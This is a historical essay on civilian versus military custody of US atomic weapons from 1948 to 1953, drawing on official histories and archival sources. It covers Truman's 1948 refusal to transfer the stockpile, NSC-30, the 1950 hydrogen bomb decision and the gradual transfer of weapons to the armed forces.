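Nobody at the meeting had asked for the responsibility of deciding when to use the bomb. Truman had made the same point on 15 July, when he told Forrestal that he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant-colonel decide" when to drop one. Forrestal assured him that the military had no thought of limiting his freedom of action. They doubted that anyone but the user of a weapon could ensure that it would work. Formally, Forrestal was asking only for custody, but Truman seems to have thought that giving it up would weaken his control over the decision to use the bomb.

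### Why Truman refused

Truman told Forrestal on 23 July that he would not transfer the weapons. He announced the decision the next day in a statement on the Commission's latest report to Congress. He said that a free society places civil authority above military power, and he listed custody of atomic weapons among "the proper functions of the civil authorities" (Truman Library, 1948).

Truman's formal letter, which reached Forrestal on 6 August, was less sweeping. He wrote that he did not "feel justified" in ordering a transfer, citing public policy, the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation.

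Truman had given Forrestal another reason in private. According to Forrestal's diary, Truman said he had refused because of political considerations connected with the coming election, and that he might reconsider the question after November. The worry was plausible, since the presidential campaign was under way and Truman had publicly championed civilian control since 1946.

Other evidence suggests that the election did not decide the matter. On 30 June, three weeks before the meeting, Truman reportedly told his counsel, Clark Clifford, that he would oppose moving the weapons "as long as I am in the White House", and that the forces would receive them only on his specific order, when they were needed. He held to this after winning the election, telling the Commission's General Advisory Committee in April 1949 that the question would stay decided for as long as he had anything to do with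 it. Lilienthal, who reported both remarks, heard them second-hand and had good reason to welcome them. Truman's conduct supports them, however, since he resisted pressure from the military and Congress to reopen the question in 1949. Perhaps he mentioned the election because it was an easier way to refuse Forrestal.

Wellerstein puts more weight on Truman's horror of the bomb. That spring Truman told the commissioners more than once that he never wanted to use atomic weapons again. When Lilienthal assured him that the Commission felt the same, he answered, "That's why I believe in a civilian Commission." This fits his outburst at Symington. In September, however, he told Forrestal and others that he prayed he would never have to order the bomb's use, but that he would do so if necessary. His dread of the weapon better explains why he wanted it held by people who shared that feeling than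 why he gave the practical reasons in his letter.

Those reasons are closer to the advice of James Webb, the director of the Bureau of the Budget. Truman had asked for Webb's views and received them in writing the day after the meeting. Webb recommended leaving the weapons with the Commission "at least for the present". He wrote that the public favoured the existing arrangement and that the Commission was doing an excellent job. He also warned that foreign governments might see a transfer during the Berlin crisis as secret preparation for war, and pointed out that the Navy and the Air Force were still disputing which of them should carry out an atomic attack.

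Webb had been more outspoken about the services in private. At a White House meeting in May, he had watched Truman give each of the Joint Chiefs written instructions that included a reprimand. Webb told Lilienthal that handing atomic bombs to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect. The services were in fact quarrelling over the Special Weapons Project, the organisation that would have held the bombs. The Air Force wanted authority over it, and the Army and Navy feared losing access to atomic weapons if that happened. On 10 September the Military Liaison Committee voted four to two to keep the Project answerable to all three service chiefs. If Truman had agreed to the transfer in July, he would have given the stockpile to an organisation whose own command was in dispute.

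The evidence suggests that Truman had made up his mind on principle before he met Forrestal and Lilienthal. Webb then gave him good practical reasons for the decision.

### The emergency transfer plan

Forrestal took the refusal personally and for a time talked of resigning. Carpenter persuaded him to stay and drafted orders for a review of how the Commission would hand over bombs in an emergency. Forrestal issued the orders on 28 July.

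The two sides had made initial arrangements by mid-April and spent the rest of the year improving them. In November, Forrestal and Lilienthal approved a statement of principles for emergency transfers. In December, the Commission and the Special Weapons Project held a joint exercise, Operation UNLIMITED, at Sandia. It began when their Washington headquarters simultaneously sent out special code words. Staff at Sandia handed over dummy weapons. Carpenter had imagined two chains of command within the military, but one of the two in the exercise was civilian.

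The exercise went smoothly. Its directors recommended repeating it every six months and exchanging the nuclear capsules in secluded places. A drill with dummies at one base could not show how the procedure would work during a surprise attack, which had been Forrestal's worry. Carpenter nevertheless thought the military had gained from losing the argument. The dispute had drawn so much attention to the faults in the old procedure that the Commission worked hard to correct them.

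The Joint Chiefs told the Special Weapons Project to train enough people to take over the whole stockpile if the President ordered it. In May 1949 the Commission agreed to let the Project help run its storage sites. Soldiers were taking over more of the daily work, although the Commission kept formal custody.

### NSC-30

The transfer plan covered how the armed forces would get the bombs but not who would then order an attack, a question Royall had put to the National Security Council in May. Senior Air Force officers regretted that he had raised it because they feared a long study would lead to restrictions on their plans. They helped the Council's staff draft an answer, NSC-30, which every member agency except the Army accepted.

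The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* concluded that the military had to be ready to use every appropriate means in a war, "including atomic weapons", and plan accordingly. The decision to use them belonged to the President, "when he considers such decision to be required". Until then, the government should not decide whether or in what circumstances it would use atomic weapons in a future war.

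The Council gave several reasons for deciding nothing in advance. Nobody could predict how a war would begin, and the military could make plans without a promise that the President would approve them. A public debate might confront Americans with a moral question before they understood what was at stake for their security. Above all, the Council did not want Soviet leaders to think that the United States might hold back, because even a hint of doubt could provoke the attack that American policy was meant to prevent.

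When the Council discussed the paper on 16 September, Royall was disappointed that it did not settle whether the country would use atomic weapons. It also left out the channels for sending the President's order to the forces, another point he had raised. The military now had instructions to prepare for atomic war, but the Commission held the bombs and the President might never authorize their use.

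Reserving the decision to the President did not protect him from pressure. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) supported the paper but warned that public opinion might force a president to use the bomb against his own inclination. He thought Americans would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided.

Truman never formally approved NSC-30, although the Office of the Secretary of Defense history states that it undoubtedly reflected his thinking. The policy did not depend on who held the bombs, so a president could later transfer them to the armed forces and still keep the decision to use them. Forrestal, unwilling to wait for a later president, raised custody with Truman again on the day the Council discussed the paper, but Truman put him off.

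## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

Truman's 1948 decision to keep the stockpile with the Commission left open how many bombs the country needed, and what kind. The Act left those decisions to the President, but Lilienthal expected the Commission to help him judge the armed forces' requests. In 1949 the Commission had little influence over a large increase in production, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb against the advice of three of its five members.

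### The production study of 1949

In its first two years the Commission met military demands largely because the armed forces asked for about as much as its plants could make. By 1949 the military wanted more. New designs tested in the Pacific had made mass production practical, and Truman was holding down the defence budget, so atomic bombs looked like an affordable way to defend western Europe. Nichols was willing to plan for a stockpile of thousands.

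On 8 April Lilienthal told the Military Liaison Committee that he could not recommend a substantial increase to the President without some knowledge of the war plans behind it. The Committee's new chairman, William Webster, instead visited the plants with Nichols to find out their maximum output and what it would cost to expand them. On 26 May Webster sent the Commission a new requirement based on their findings. The Commission's staff calculated that meeting it would take another uranium plant and a water supply for an extra reactor, at a cost of at least $230 million.

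Lilienthal felt that Webster was ordering atomic bombs as if they were mess kits or rifles. He feared that the Joint Chiefs would present a rule of thumb as a considered military judgement, which the President could not effectively challenge. He did not object to a larger stockpile as such. Hewlett and Duncan think he was partly repeating an old warning, since his own staff had long helped the military work out its requirements. They also point out that Webster's task was harder than the Commission could see, because the number of bombs depended on Air Force targets, the choice of bomb sizes and designs that were still changing.

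Lilienthal was in a poor position to fight that summer. On 22 May Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, the senior Republican on the Joint Committee, demanded his resignation for "incredible mismanagement". The commissioners were so busy defending themselves that they did not consider a reply to Webster until 23 June. The hearings ran until late August, and the committee's majority cleared the Commission.

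On 26 July Truman appointed a special committee of the National Security Council, which looked like a victory for Lilienthal. Its members were Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson, and Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal as Secretary of Defense. In *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, Truman put the cost of the new plants at $300 million, plus about $60 million a year to run them. He asked how much security this would buy, how it would affect foreign relations, and what would happen if he cut other defence spending to pay for it. He also wanted the committee to consider the calculations behind the military's figures, and he told both agencies to give it all the help it needed.

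The committee never reached the calculations. Secretary Johnson held that the Commission was the "producer" of weapons and should not help the "consumer" decide what it needed. The Pentagon wrote most of the draft report that the commissioners discussed on 14 September. The Defense Department alone supplied its conclusion that a substantial increase would serve national security, and the staff from the other two agencies had seen no evidence for it, according to Hewlett and Duncan. On 5 October Lilienthal reluctantly agreed to send the report to Truman as the best the Commission could do. Truman approved the expansion two weeks later.

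### The Soviet test and the "Super"

By then it had become much harder to argue for fewer bombs. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had picked up radioactivity over the North Pacific. A panel under Vannevar Bush concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb on 29 August, about two years earlier than intelligence sources had predicted. Truman announced the news on 23 September.

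Strauss did not think making more atomic bombs was a sufficient answer. In a memorandum to Lilienthal on 5 October, he called for a "quantum jump" to the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, whose atoms would fuse instead of splitting and release far more energy. Designers also expected to need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. They would have to make it in reactors that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs.

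Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make a bigger explosion, with no theoretical limit on its size. The Commission expected a Super to release between 100 and 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, though nobody yet knew whether the deuterium would burn.

Strauss had lunch on 5 October with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. When Souers raised the Super with Truman, the President seemed to know nothing about it, but he wanted Strauss to get the question to the White House quickly.

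Several physicists were already campaigning for the hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller had been interested in the idea for years. Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, from the Berkeley laboratory, met him at Los Alamos on 7 October and then flew to Washington, where they had lunch with McMahon, by then chairman of the Joint Committee. Lawrence also asked Nichols to help persuade the Joint Chiefs to state a military requirement for the weapon. The armed forces had not yet asked for the weapon, and as late as 3 November Strauss remarked that the Commission did not know whether they wanted it.

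### The General Advisory Committee's report

Lilienthal consulted the Commission's scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of its nine members met in Washington from 28 to 30 October. They heard the diplomat George Kennan on the Soviet Union and two physicists on the technical prospects. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told them that the Super's main advantage would be psychological.

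In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee wanted the Commission to study how to produce more fissile material and recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so it was not calling for disarmament. The members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, although only a full test could prove that a design worked.

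No member would support developing it with high priority, partly because so much of the theory was uncertain. The members also objected that a bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles could not be aimed only at military targets, and they thought its use would carry the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had. They saw no prospect that smaller versions would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs.

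All eight agreed that it would be wrong at that moment to commit the country to an all-out effort to develop the Super. They differed over how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Oppenheimer, James Conant, Hartley Rowe, Cyril Smith, Lee DuBridge and Oliver Buckley said that it should never be produced. They argued that the danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage and that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide". They did not believe that American work on it would deter the Soviet Union from building one. If Soviet leaders used a Super, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by holding back, the country could set an example that put some limits on total war.

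Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was less absolute. They wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought the pledge would be worth having even without inspectors, because the United States would probably detect preparations that led to a test. The main report described their commitment as dependent on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi did not specify what to do if the Soviet Union refused, but Hewlett and Duncan presume that they would reluctantly have favoured development. Fermi later testified that one should try to outlaw the weapon "before it was born" (Polenberg, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002).

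The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Sweden. He had written to Oppenheimer that he would need to hear some good arguments before he could bring himself to recommend against the programme. The committee's unanimity therefore included only the members present, and it weakened slightly afterwards. In December the committee reported that nobody wished to change his view, but Buckley, who had signed the majority statement, wrote that the country should not publicly renounce research on the Super.

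McMahon complained that the scientists had gone far beyond their competence by making moral and political arguments. Hewlett and Duncan think that the advisers gave up some of their protection from political attack by going beyond technical arguments. But the Commission had invited such arguments. Commissioner Sumner Pike's letter setting the meeting's subject asked whether the country would use a Super if it had one, and what its military value would be.

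### The commissioners divide

The commissioners could not agree on a single recommendation. On 9 November Lilienthal took their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), to the White House with the scientists' report attached. In it, the commissioners explained that they ordinarily took full responsibility for developing new types of weapon after consulting the Defense Department, but that the implications of this one were so great that they were laying it before the President. They recognised that the decision was his.

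Lilienthal, Pike and Henry Smyth advised Truman not to develop the Super "at this time" and to say so publicly. Lilienthal objected mainly to the country's growing reliance on weapons of mass destruction. He thought Americans already overvalued the atomic bomb, and that a Super would add nothing to the nation's strength while persuading much of the world that the United States was resigned to war.

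Smyth, a physicist, doubted that the Super would give the United States a military advantage even if the Soviet Union built one. He wanted to use a decision against building it to reopen talks on international control. He also argued that a refusal would be easier to reverse than an order to go ahead at full speed. In January, Pike told the Joint Committee that indecision had led him to agree with Smyth.

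The other two commissioners, Gordon Dean and Strauss, wanted Truman to approach the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, and the Defense Department agreed, they thought the United States should build the bomb and announce the fact. Dean argued that a public renunciation would offer the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake western Europe's confidence, without any good effect on the Kremlin. He also argued that a single weapon that could obliterate Moscow might make Soviet leaders postpone a war.

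Strauss thought the Commission should have waited for the views of the State and Defense departments before writing to Truman. In his own letter later that month he dropped the idea of approaching Moscow first and urged development "at the highest priority". He thought it unwise for the United States to renounce a weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have.

The Commission was less firmly opposed than its three-to-two vote suggests. Only Lilienthal rejected the Super on principle. When Congressman Charles Elston questioned the commissioners on 27 January, neither Smyth nor Pike would say whether he still opposed it.

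### Congress and the Joint Chiefs

The Joint Committee was the other civilian check on the atomic programme, and its chairman, McMahon, wanted more weapons than the Commission did. In July 1949 he had written to Secretary Johnson that military requirements merely reflected what the Commission could produce. Lilienthal had made much the same complaint, but McMahon drew the opposite conclusion. He and the committee's staff director, William Borden, believed that strategic bombing was the foundation of American defence and that the country could never have enough atomic bombs.

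They were arguing for a larger stockpile without knowing the size of the existing one. At a hearing on 29 September, Borden's staff report again raised the committee's lack of access to the figures, and McMahon said this made it hard for members to share responsibility for the nation's defence.

McMahon told Teller that the scientists' report made him sick. On 21 November he answered it in a letter to Truman of about 5,000 words. He saw no moral difference between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. He argued that the Super might also free atomic bombs for use against other targets. Above all, he feared that catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the Super first.

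Two days later, in *The United States Military Position* (1949), the Joint Chiefs called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a thermonuclear weapon when the United States did not. They wanted the country to find out urgently whether such a weapon was possible. On 13 January, however, they wrote that they saw no need for a crash programme to build one.

The Joint Committee was more impatient. On 20 January, after hearing Bradley and Robert LeBaron, Webster's successor on the Military Liaison Committee, its members concluded that the Commission should start building production plants for the Super while scientists were still testing whether it would work. McMahon held back a formal recommendation that day because the committee had heard only from the Defense Department. Truman was already concerned about such pressure in November, when Lilienthal told him he was resigning and Truman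 said he wanted a successor who would not let the Joint Committee or the military take over the project.

### A debate behind closed doors

On November 18 Truman gave the question to the special committee of Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, having accepted neither side's advice. Their staffs were to examine its political, military and technical aspects.

The Commission's staff again found that the Defense Department had complete access to the Commission's technical data but disclosed almost nothing about its own estimates of the Super's value. Paul Fine, a physicist on the staff, tried to estimate its value himself. He calculated that unless Supers were very large, they would destroy barely more area than the atomic bombs that the same plants and materials could produce. He also doubted that there were enough targets for weapons that large. The Defense Department's first draft did not analyse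 these points and largely repeated the Joint Chiefs' conclusions.

The three principals met on 22 December but reached no conclusion. Johnson and LeBaron insisted that the decision was technical, while Lilienthal said that it could not be separated from the whole course of American policy.

When the Joint Chiefs wrote their reply to the General Advisory Committee in January, Lilienthal wanted Oppenheimer to see it. Truman ruled that the paper was confidential advice to the President and let Lilienthal show it only to the other commissioners, so the scientists could not read the military's criticism or answer it.

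The public knew even less. The scientists had asked the government to declassify enough for an informed public statement, and all five commissioners thought public discussion was inevitable and desirable. It began by accident on 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, who had sponsored the War Department's bill in 1945, mentioned the Super on a New York television programme while attacking scientists for leaking secrets. The newspapers missed the remark until the Washington Post reported it on 18 November. Truman then summoned McMahon and the Attorney General and told them to stop the leaks.

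The government kept the issue secret for too long to allow a proper public debate. Full newspaper coverage came only in mid-January, about two weeks before the decision, when most officials had already chosen sides. The publicity mainly added to the pressure for a quick answer, which cut short the government's own debate. Acheson told Lilienthal on 26 January that any further delay would hardly produce the calm review he wanted.

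### The meeting of 31 January 1950

The special committee met again on the morning of 31 January. Hewlett and Duncan think the outcome was already settled and the members had only to prepare a record to support it. Acheson read recommendations by his adviser Gordon Arneson that the Commission find out whether a Super was feasible and that the President defer any decision to produce it until the State and Defense departments had reviewed national policy. Secretary Johnson asked Acheson to remove the promise to defer production and to shorten the public announcement, and Acheson agreed.

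Lilienthal then asked to state his objections. He said that since 1947 the Commission had never received information supporting the military's weapon requirements, and that someone had to examine the assumptions behind them "if there was to be any substance to the principle of civilian control". He wanted the government first to ask whether it should rely so completely on weapons of mass destruction. He no longer considered the moral issue, or even the question of whether to build the Super, to be central. Acheson disagreed with little of this but saw no practical alternative, since Congress was pressing too hard for the President to wait.

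The proposed policy review would not include the Commission. Acheson explained that a five-member body was awkward to work with, and that its chairman did not have the rank of a department head. He also worried that the Act would require the Commission to tell the Joint Committee about the review. Lilienthal did not contest these reasons. *NSC 68* (1950) quotes the review's terms of reference, which name only the secretaries of State and Defense.

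The three men reached Truman's office at about 12.35. Truman told them that the United States should never use such weapons but that Soviet behaviour left him no choice except to make them. When Lilienthal began to repeat his objections, Truman interrupted to say that a quiet study would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not made his unfortunate statement. The three men left before 12.45.

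In his announcement, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, Truman cited his responsibility as commander in chief and said he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

### Did civilian control fail?

Civilian control, as Lilienthal understood it, failed. He wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to test military claims before they reached the President, and the Defense Department kept it from doing so twice within a year. Custody of the stockpile did not entitle the Commission to see a target list or refuse an order to develop a weapon.

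The Act did not give the Commission the final decision on the hydrogen bomb, and all five commissioners acknowledged that it was the President's to make. The generals did not impose the weapon on him. The campaign for it began with Commissioner Lewis Strauss and a few physicists, and the senator who pushed hardest for it, Brien McMahon, had sponsored the 1946 Act. Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, the three members of the committee that advised Truman on the decision, were also civilians. Their advice conflicted, and Truman chose between their positions. He was elected, so voters could hold him responsible for the choice, which they could not do with Lilienthal or Oppenheimer.

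This second reading gives a better account of who had authority, but it is less convincing about how well the arrangement worked. In July 1949 Truman had asked his advisers to consider the military's calculations, and he never got that analysis. A civilian president can have formal control of a decision and still depend on the armed forces for the facts he would need to question them.

A proper military study might not have changed Truman's mind about the Super. Judging by Fine's figures, it could have embarrassed the weapon's supporters, but Truman's stated reason was Soviet behaviour, which did not depend on the number of suitable targets. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article written after the government declassified most of the scientists' report, argues that their opposition was basically correct, but even if it was, they had no right to make the decision for him.

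The Commission kept some influence over how fast the work went. On the afternoon of 31 January Smyth softened the Joint Committee's demands for a crash effort by warning that such an effort could delay better atomic bombs. Foster later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had directed the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together. On 2 February LeBaron used the military's share of that authority to press the Commission to make more tritium than the tests required, although he admitted that the armed forces had not yet stated a requirement for the bomb. On 10 February Pike told the Joint Committee that the Commission was planning to make the extra tritium, even if this stretched the President's order a little.

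Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that in August it was still impossible to say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

Lilienthal left office on 15 February, but the special committee continued. According to *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952), in Foreign Relations of the United States, the three agencies understood by September 1952 that Truman wanted the committee's advice before he made any decision on major production goals or on the advance deployment or use of atomic weapons. The Commission's chairman therefore had a regular place among the President's advisers on these questions, alongside the secretaries of State and Defense.

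## The first transfers to the armed forces, 1950–1953

When Lilienthal left office in February 1950, the Commission still had custody of every American atomic weapon, but the armed forces already did most of the work of looking after them. At Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, 11 Commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel. According to the Department of Defense history, the military staff consisted of two assembly teams of 77 technicians each, another 140 to 150 technical and administrative people, and roughly 200 guards. Under the Commission's supervision, the military staff inspected, maintained and converted the bombs and retired old ones, working on both the nuclear components and the nonnuclear assemblies.

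The other storage sites had followed the same pattern since June 1949. The Commission did not have enough staff to run them without military help, and it had no plan to change that. The Special Weapons Project now had about 1,500 trained people maintaining the bombs, which undercut one of the Commission's main arguments from 1948, that the forces lacked the skill to do so. The eleven civilians at Site Baker were there to supervise and to keep account of the weapons. They could not have stopped the garrison from taking a bomb, although the law forbade anyone to remove one without the Commission's authority.

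### Dividing the bomb

According to Wainstein and colleagues, the Commission itself proposed in March 1950 to give the Defense Department custody of the stockpile's nonnuclear assemblies. The Commission would keep the nuclear components, but military technicians would take over their routine maintenance. The Joint Chiefs supported the plan, provided the two agencies agreed on the terms.

Because the capsules were separate from the rest of the weapon, this was a much smaller concession than the one Forrestal had wanted. A president could decide later whether to release any capsules, how many, and where to send them. Truman had refused to hand over the whole stockpile in 1948, but the requests he received from 1950 were smaller and easier to grant.

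The Defense Department's general counsel advised on 10 April that the President's power to deliver weapons covered parts of bombs as well as complete ones. On 14 June Truman approved the permanent transfer of 90 nonnuclear assemblies for the Mark IV bomb, to be used for training.

The Special Weapons Project wanted its teams to practise on bombs as they came out of storage. It argued that a team could prove it would keep up with the war plans only if it often assembled bombs continuously for several days. The Air Force and the Navy needed assemblies to train their own crews, and the Defense Department wanted to find out whether the stockpile was ready for combat.

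### Britain, Guam and the aircraft carriers

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June. American planners worried that the Soviet Union might be using the war as a distraction before an attack on western Europe. According to Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988), General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, received orders on 8 July to repeat the deployment of B-29 bombers made during the Berlin blockade. The bombers sent in 1948 had not been equipped to carry atomic bombs, but this time the Joint Chiefs wanted to store the bombs' nonnuclear assemblies in Britain.

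LeBaron, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, persuaded the commissioners to ask Truman for permission. The next day Secretary Johnson went to see Truman with Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman. Truman agreed, and twenty days later he approved more assemblies for Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, and for an aircraft carrier.

With the non-nuclear assemblies already in place, fast aircraft could bring the nuclear capsules from the United States, and the bombers could make their first attacks sooner. The assemblies were by far the largest part of the load, and the Korean War had left transport aircraft scarce. Each service became accountable for the assemblies at its own bases or on its own ships, under the technical direction of the Special Weapons Project. The Commission kept the nuclear components in the United States.

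The Department of Defense history dates LeBaron's meeting with the commissioners to 10 June, two weeks before the war began. The date should almost certainly be 10 July, because the same passage gives the war as the reason for the request. It also calls Dean chairman, and Hewlett and Duncan begin their account of his chairmanship after the war broke out. Wainstein and colleagues also put the request after the invasion. A July meeting fits the other dates as well. Truman would have approved the British shipment on 11 July, three days after the order to LeMay, and the second shipment on 31 July.

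By the end of July there were 89 sets of nonnuclear components in Britain. Wainstein and colleagues report that another 15 went to the carrier Coral Sea in August, while the Department of Defense history gives the number as 11, on the carrier that sailed for the Mediterranean in September. The Air Force reluctantly agreed to the carrier shipment and opposed further shipments unless the Strategic Air Command controlled the components. Truman nevertheless allowed assemblies on the carriers Franklin D. Roosevelt and Midway. In January 1952 he approved storage at American air bases in French Morocco, and the French were not to be told.

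None of these approvals included authority to use the weapons. On 25 August 1950 Truman also told the Secretary of Defense that he would not approve further deployments until the special committee of the National Security Council had considered them. Dean now sat on that committee with the secretaries of State and Defense.

### The nine bombs of 1951

China's intervention in Korea at the end of November 1950 drove the American-led forces into retreat. Dingman identifies four moments in the first year of the war when Truman's government considered how to use its atomic advantage, and he regards the last, in April 1951, as the most serious. That spring the Joint Chiefs asked Truman for a small number of complete bombs.

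The request did not go through Dean. The Department of Defense history says only that he "somehow found out" about it and telephoned the White House. He and the other commissioners believed that the Commission remained responsible for safeguarding nuclear material even after the military received it. They also expected the chairman, along with the secretaries of State and Defense, to be able to advise the President before he transferred nuclear weapons or used one against a particular target.

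Truman invited Dean to the White House on the afternoon of 6 April. To Dean's dismay, Truman had already decided to approve the transfer. Dean had wanted a say in that decision, and Truman's instructions of the previous August gave him good reason to expect one, but Truman seems to have set his own procedure aside. Dean did leave with a definite impression that Truman would consult the Commission and the State Department before deciding to use the bombs.

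The order covered nine bombs, the first complete weapons that a president had transferred from the Commission to the armed forces. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, his personal representative for their custody. Vandenberg was also to act as executive agent of the Joint Chiefs. The arrangement kept a direct link to the President, but the custodian was now a serving officer. Hewlett and Duncan call the episode "a break in civilian custody of weapons" in their table of contents. According to the Department of Defense history, the bombs moved to Guam in late June, where an Air Force special weapons unit took charge of them.

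Truman had kept to his 1948 position in one respect, since the forces received the bombs only on his specific order. The nine bombs were about two per cent of the stockpile, and he never authorised their use in Korea.

Five days after approving the transfer, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who had publicly challenged his policy of keeping the war limited. The editor's introduction to Ludan (2005), *Commentary on the Truman-MacArthur Controversy*, ranks the dismissal among the most famous exercises of civilian control over the military in American history. The public did not know that Truman had also ended the Commission's monopoly on complete bombs that week.

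The two decisions may have been connected. Truman was moving atomic bombs closer to the war and had good reason to want a commander there who would follow his policy. But neither the Department of Defense history nor Wainstein and colleagues mention the dismissal in describing the transfer, and Truman had given the bombs to Vandenberg, so he did not need to remove MacArthur to keep them from him. Dingman writes that in July 1950 the Joint Chiefs had set aside a suggestion from their chairman, Omar Bradley, to put atomic weapons at MacArthur's disposal, partly because they did not trust MacArthur's judgement.

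### An offer the Joint Chiefs refused

In March 1951, a few weeks before the transfer, Dean told the Military Liaison Committee that Commission custody was an empty concept because the military was already doing so much of the work. He thought the real issue was how to divide the responsibilities sensibly, and he was not trying to keep every bomb in civilian hands.

In April the Commission and the Committee jointly proposed giving the Defense Department enough nuclear components to match the assemblies it already had overseas. This would have given the forces far more than nine complete bombs. The Joint Chiefs, who had supported military custody since 1948, rejected the proposal as "untimely" without explaining why.

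Rivalry between the services may have led the Joint Chiefs to leave the nuclear capsules with the Commission in 1951 rather than decide which service should have them. Some of the nonnuclear assemblies were on carriers, so matching them with capsules would have given the Navy complete bombs. The Air Force had already objected to storing even the nonnuclear parts at sea outside the control of the Strategic Air Command. When the Navy raised the overseas deployment of nuclear components in January 1952, the Joint Chiefs argued about it until October.

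The two sides were also slow to settle who would run the storage sites. In August 1951 the Commission and the Defense Department made an agreement on stockpile operations, but they did not put it into effect until June 1952, when the Special Weapons Project took command of the national storage sites. The Department of Defense history says that neither side seemed eager to commit itself.

### The Agreed Concepts of 1952

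On 11 December 1951 the Joint Chiefs reopened the custody question. They told the Secretary of Defense that divided responsibility was harming the country and that the forces needed enough weapons of their own to be ready and flexible. The next month they stated the minimum number of weapons needed for military operations, which was more than the Commission could produce for years. The Defense Department concluded that, until production caught up, it should have custody of every weapon except those the Commission took back for quality inspection. In the 1940s the scarcity of bombs had been a reason to keep them under close civilian control.

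Truman was still cautious, even about bombs without capsules. In June 1952 the Joint Chiefs submitted a long-range programme for storing more nonnuclear components overseas. When the Secretary of Defense discussed it with him, Truman said he would release reasonable numbers to carriers and to places under firm American control. He would send them to other countries only if those countries were politically and economically stable and had enough American troops to protect the weapons. He was inclined to think the nonnuclear components needed to be kept as secure as the fissile material.

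Truman also answered the request by citing the services' own assurance that they could move components quickly by air. Unless they had overstated this, he said, the amounts he had already authorised should be enough for any plans he knew of. The Joint Chiefs replied that in wartime enemy action and poor communications would delay deliveries. They considered the risk of storing complete weapons abroad no greater than the risk they already accepted for American troops and other equipment there. Truman did approve further nonnuclear components for Britain, Guam and the carriers on 22 July.

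Meanwhile he had asked the special committee to study the Joint Chiefs' proposal on custody. Its paper, "Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons", set out a new division of responsibilities, and Truman approved it on 10 September 1952. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States has four main provisions on custody:

- The Defense Department should have custody of all atomic weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required.
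- The Commission should have custody of the remainder.
- The Defense Department should guard and operate every storage site, including the Commission's. At Commission sites its technicians would also maintain and modify weapons under Commission supervision.
- The Commission should have access to weapons in military custody whenever it decided that this was necessary, for example to see how storage conditions affected them.

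The dispute, which in 1948 had been over who should have custody, was now over how many weapons the Commission and the military would each hold. The Commission's share depended on how many weapons the military needed inside the United States, and the paper set no limit on that number.

Another provision covered how many weapons the country should make. The Defense Department would state its requirements, the Commission would propose production goals based on those requirements and its own capabilities, and the President would decide. The Commission could therefore tell the President that its plants could not meet a requirement. Lilienthal had wanted the military's reasons examined, but the procedure did not provide for that.

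The paper also provided that if the President decided to use atomic weapons, he would authorise the Secretary of Defense to do so, on whatever conditions he chose. In April 1951 the staff of the National Security Council had expected the President to send the necessary orders to both the Secretary of Defense and the Commission's chairman. If the weapons were already in military custody, the Commission would no longer have to deliver anything before an attack.

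Dean proposed changes to the draft. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, accepted them after learning that they were meant to clarify the language and did not alter the substance. Truman approved the paper only as a basis for more detailed plans, so his approval did not itself transfer any weapons.

### The Pentagon asks for the whole stockpile

The Defense Department soon sought broader custody. A study of the custody situation as of 30 September 1952 predicted that the growing stockpile would make storage "big business" within a decade and require business-like methods. It proposed that the military take custody of both parts of every bomb at all storage sites, except bombs returned for quality inspection. The Commission would keep only legal and "technical" custody of the fissile material. The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs planned to ask the President for an executive order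 to this effect, but suspended the plan after consulting the Secretary of State and Dean.

They tried again under Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953. In March his aide Robert Cutler sent the Pentagon the Commission's plan for transferring weapons in an emergency. The Commission estimated that its order would reach the storage sites twelve minutes after the President acted. Roger Kyes, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions, and that in a real emergency officials would have to notify many people at widely scattered places.

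Kyes then argued for transferring every completed weapon, because a bomb was part of a larger weapons system and should not be separated from it. He said that divided custody duplicated work, increased the risk of war plans leaking, and would become more complicated as the stockpile grew. Wainstein and colleagues note that Forrestal had made the same arguments in 1948, but that the danger had become more serious since then because the Soviet Union now had atomic bombs and aircraft that could deliver them.

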